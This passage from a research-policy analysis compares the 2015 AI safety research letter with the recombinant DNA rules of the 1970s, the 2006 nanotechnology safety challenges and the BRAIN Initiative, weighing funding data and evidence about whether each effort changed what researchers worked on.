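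The rules affected the race to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to clone the human gene, which required a P4 laboratory, so they flew to Porton Down, a British military research centre, to use one. Genentech, a company Boyer had co-founded, worked with academic partners to build the gene chemically instead. This method fell under much lighter rules, and they announced success the same year. The rules influenced where Gilbert's group worked and made Genentech's method more attractive, but both groups kept insulin as their goal.

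The restrictions probably slowed some topics more than others. Cloning tumour viruses was among the most restricted work until 1979, and some cancer researchers complained of lost years. Nobody seems to have measured the difference, although NIH's rules would make it fairly easy to compare the growth of topics that needed P3 or P4 laboratories with the growth of topics that needed only P1, before 1976 and after 1979.

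Some regulation would probably have come without the letter. Berg had described his plans in 1971 at a summer school in Sicily, where, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, about eighty people sat up until midnight arguing about the hazards of genetic engineering. Once politicians and journalists heard of such worries, they were unlikely to ignore them. The letter and the meeting more plausibly affected when the rules came and who wrote them. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that individual scientists organised Asilomar, whereas states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into effect a month later.

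Historians reassessed the 1975 Asilomar meeting for its fiftieth anniversary. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that its legacy is an approach to scientific self-regulation rather than the particular rules it produced. AI researchers have treated the meeting as a model. The AAAI panel on long-term AI futures met at Asilomar in 2009, and the Future of Life Institute held its January 2017 conference there.

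The city of Cambridge, near Boston, stopped some of the riskier genetic engineering research for several months in 1976 and then passed its own ordinance. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) argues that local rules in the Boston area enabled the biotechnology industry to operate there instead of holding research back. If so, the debate over hazards may have increased the amount of genetic engineering despite the pause.

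### Nanotechnology safety

Nanotechnology is the closest match to the 2015 letter, because researchers in that field also wanted people to study a new technology's risks early. It deals with matter at about 1 to 100 nanometres (a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick). Materials can behave differently at this size, which makes them useful but also makes it hard to be sure they are safe. The obvious worry was that some of the new carbon fibres might cause harm like asbestos, because they had a similar shape. Asbestos's long, thin fibres cause lung disease, while shorter particles of the same chemical make-up do much less harm.

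In November 2006 Andrew Maynard and 13 colleagues set five challenges in *Nature*, each with a deadline. They acknowledged that they couldn't set the world's research agenda alone but hoped to inspire people who could. Ten years later Maynard and one co-author, Robert Aitken, judged the results. The table gives their verdicts as reported by Warheit (2018) in *Hazard and risk assessment strategies for nanoparticle exposures*.

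| Challenge | Deadline set in 2006 | Verdict in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments to measure exposure in air and water | 2009 to 2016 | Little significant progress |
| Methods for testing toxicity | 2011 to 2021 | Progress, judged partly by the number of hazard studies |
| Models to predict harm | 2016 | Little significant progress |
| Ways to assess a product's effects over its whole life | 2011 | Progress, judged partly by the number of assessments |
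| Strategic research programmes | 2007 | Considerable progress, especially in funding |

Maynard and Aitken were judging their own proposal, which Warheit had also signed, so none of them was neutral. They still found "critical shortfalls" in some areas and thought the five goals were as relevant as they had been ten years earlier, according to *‘Safe handling of nanotechnology’ ten years on* (2016), from the Institute of Occupational Medicine, which Aitken ran.

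The verdict on toxicity may be generous, because the 2006 call was for validated tests, including tests on cells that could replace some animal experiments, and a large number of hazard studies doesn't meet that goal. Rasmussen, Sayre and colleagues (2025), in *25 years of research and regulation*, credit the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with new official guidelines for testing nanomaterials. These cover particle size, how particles disperse in water, and what happens when animals inhale them. But non-animal tests were generally still not validated for nanomaterials, 14 years after the deadline for validating the first cell tests. Nanomaterials also remained difficult to measure in complex mixtures such as food or soil.

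Public money did grow. The table gives US federal spending on research into the environmental, health and safety effects of nanotechnology.

| Fiscal year | Safety research | Share of federal nanotechnology research |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $35 million | – |
| 2006 | $38 million | 3% |
| 2010 | $90 million | 5% |
| 2014–2016 | about $100 million a year | – |
| 2024 | $54 million | 2.4% |
| 2026 (proposed) | $16 million | 1.1% |

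The figures for 2006 and 2010 come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Those for 2005 and 2014–2016 come from the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates the research. The last two rows use a category called "responsible development" in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). This category may not match the older one exactly, so the fall since 2016 could be smaller than it looks. The White House (2016) put safety at about 10% of the nanotechnology budget, but that figure seems to include relevant work inside other programmes.

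Some of the growth may have come from relabelling, as with AI safety. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) found that 18% of the 2010 safety projects it reviewed were not clearly about risk. Taking 18% off the 2010 total would leave $74 million, still almost twice the 2006 figure. GAO also recommended that the government set targets and time frames for the research. In 2016 an official told GAO that none had been published, so nobody was ever required to meet the deadlines in the 2006 call.

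The timing fits an effect of the call reasonably well. Safety spending rose by 8% between 2005 and 2006, before the call appeared, and then by an average of 24% a year until 2010. But one year of growth is far too little to establish an earlier trend, and plenty of other people were asking for the same thing:

- *Nanotechnology: Looking As We Leap* described two federal safety programmes that were already in preparation in 2004, and a meeting that June of officials from 25 countries and the European Union.
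- In November 2005, 70 experts met in Spain to discuss how to characterise nanoparticles, measure exposure and test for harm, which covers much of the 2006 list.
- In September 2006 the chair of the House Science Committee complained that the government lacked urgency.
- The OECD set up its working party on nanomaterials in 2006 as well.

The US government would therefore very likely have increased its spending without the call. Maynard and his colleagues may have added to the pressure, and they gave officials a convenient list. European governments were also increasing their spending. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Fact Sheet* (2010) estimated that the European Union and its members would spend about $100 million on nanotechnology safety through 2010, compared with $254 million in the United States from 2005 to 2009.

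Hazard studies multiplied while instruments and models lagged, probably in part because toxicologists could test a new particle on cells or mice with methods they already had, whereas a cheap sampler that a factory worker could wear required new engineering. Climate modellers could likewise start at once on the simulations Paul Crutzen asked for. According to Warheit, one reviewer had selected more than 10,000 publications on the biological effects of nanomaterials and had read over 6,000 of them.

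Many of these studies were of limited use for judging real risks. ENPRA, a large European project, tested ten nanomaterials on cells and in mice. The researchers put particles into the animals' windpipes and followed the mice for only 24 hours, whereas workers would breathe in small amounts for years. A long-term inhalation study in rats can take two years and cost about $2 million. At that price, the US safety budget of $100 million a year would pay for only 50 such studies, far fewer than the number of nanomaterials. Testing every material the old way was not feasible, which was partly why the 2006 call included a request for better methods.

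### The BRAIN Initiative

In 2012 Paul Alivisatos, Rafael Yuste and four colleagues proposed a project to record every signal from every neuron in a brain circuit. They planned to start with small animals such as worms and flies and reach the mouse cortex in about 15 years. Their aim was precise enough that anyone could later check progress by the number of neurons a laboratory had recorded. In April 2013 President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative, which drew on their idea.

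NIH asked a committee of neuroscientists what to do rather than simply funding the proposal. In 2014 the committee recommended seven priorities, including a census of cell types, maps of the brain's wiring and research on human volunteers. R&D World reported that the committee wanted $4.5 billion of new money over ten years. So most of the research followed a broader plan than the one in the original call.

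The BRAIN Initiative's budget was large but unsteady. It started at $100 million, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, and has paid for more than 1,500 projects. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* lists $620 million for 2022, $680 million for 2023, $402 million for 2024 and $321 million for 2025. Much of the money came from a 2016 law that set yearly amounts in advance and ended with fiscal 2026. In 2023, when the law provided an unusually large amount, Congress cut the initiative's regular budget by $238 million, and it didn't restore the cut when the law's contribution fell the next year. NIH spends about $10 billion a year on neuroscience in total, so even at its peak the initiative was well under a tenth of that.

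The best evidence on whether research changed comes from the initiative's own staff. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023* (Bader, Bingham and colleagues, 2025) assessed the initiative's programmes on brain circuits, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. Every project had to combine behaving animals or people, recordings of changing brain activity, and quantitative methods. This funding rule guaranteed that the funded work used that combination, but that doesn't show how many of the winners already worked that way.

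Bader and colleagues report that NIH's other spending on comparable neuroscience grew by 4.2% a year and that the circuits programmes added another 12.5% a year. They describe this as a more than fourfold increase. It isn't clear whether they mean four times the money or four times the growth rate (16.7 / 4.2 = 4.0).

Bader and colleagues also compared each paper's citations with those of other papers on similar topics from the same year. An average paper would score about 1, and the median scores for the BRAIN programmes ranged from 1.2 to 2.6. A reviewer objected that any competitive grant programme might do as well, because grant reviewers choose promising projects. The team agreed to add a comparison with ordinary NIH grants.

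Their figures on later funding are more relevant to whether researchers changed direction. Some 30% of the small exploratory awards to individual laboratories led to a later NIH grant for related work by the same researchers, as did 76% of the exploratory awards to teams. The rates for comparable NIH programmes outside the initiative were 73% to 95%, so there is no sign that BRAIN money kept researchers on a topic longer than other NIH money did. Researchers who got no later grant may have continued without NIH's support, or moved on because the first project had answered the question.

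Some of the methods were advancing anyway. In March 2013, two weeks before Obama's announcement, Misha Ahrens and colleagues published a way to image more than 80% of the neurons in a larval zebrafish's brain about once a second, though that is too slow to catch every signal. Private foundations paid for the first version of Neuropixels, thin probes that record from hundreds of neurons at once and soon became standard equipment. The initiative later supported newer versions and paid for software to analyse such recordings, so it probably helped the methods spread faster. NIH had also run a joint neuroscience programme since 2004, and one view quoted in The Transmitter is that the growing burden of brain disease raised funding too.

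### How the 2015 letter compares

| | Precision of the request | Money relative to the field | Binding force | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | High: named experiments to stop | None of its own, but NIH could withdraw grants | Strong for federally funded work | Near-universal compliance reported; effect on topics not measured |
| Nanotechnology safety, 2006 | High: five challenges with deadlines | Safety rose from 3% to 5% of US nanotechnology research by 2010 | None | More funding and hazard studies; little progress on instruments or models |
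| Brain mapping, 2012 | High in the proposal, broader in the final plan | Under a tenth of NIH neuroscience at its peak | Conditions on the funded projects only | Well-cited papers, with no comparison group at first |
| The 2015 letter | Low: a broad aim and an open-ended list | About 0.2% of US government AI research a year, but over a third of specialised safety spending in 2016 | None | Safety papers rose from about 2017; most early grant papers continued old work |

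Spread over three years, the $7 million comes to about 0.2% of the $1.1 billion that the US government spent on unclassified AI research in 2015. Nanotechnology safety already had about 15 times as large a share of its parent field's funding in 2006, before the five challenges were published, but it still fell short on several of them by 2016. It would be surprising if a vaguer request with much less money had redirected AI research on its own.

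The letter had one advantage over the nanotechnology call that the table doesn't show. AI experiments are far cheaper and quicker than inhalation studies, so a small amount of money or encouragement could have led to more research.

Comparing the "measured effect" column across rows is risky because each field measured something different. Biologists looked at compliance, nanotechnologists counted studies and dollars, and NIH counted citations. In all three cases, people who had taken part in the effort supplied much of the evidence. The requests also differed in kind, and it is much easier to see whether people have stopped a named experiment than whether they have started enough research on a broad subject.

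Governments also tend to support calls that suit their existing plans, so money and rules are partly a sign that change was already coming. Obama's officials wanted an ambitious science project, and NIH had good reason to prefer its own rules on genetic engineering to a law from Congress. Musk may be a smaller example, since he was already worried about AI.
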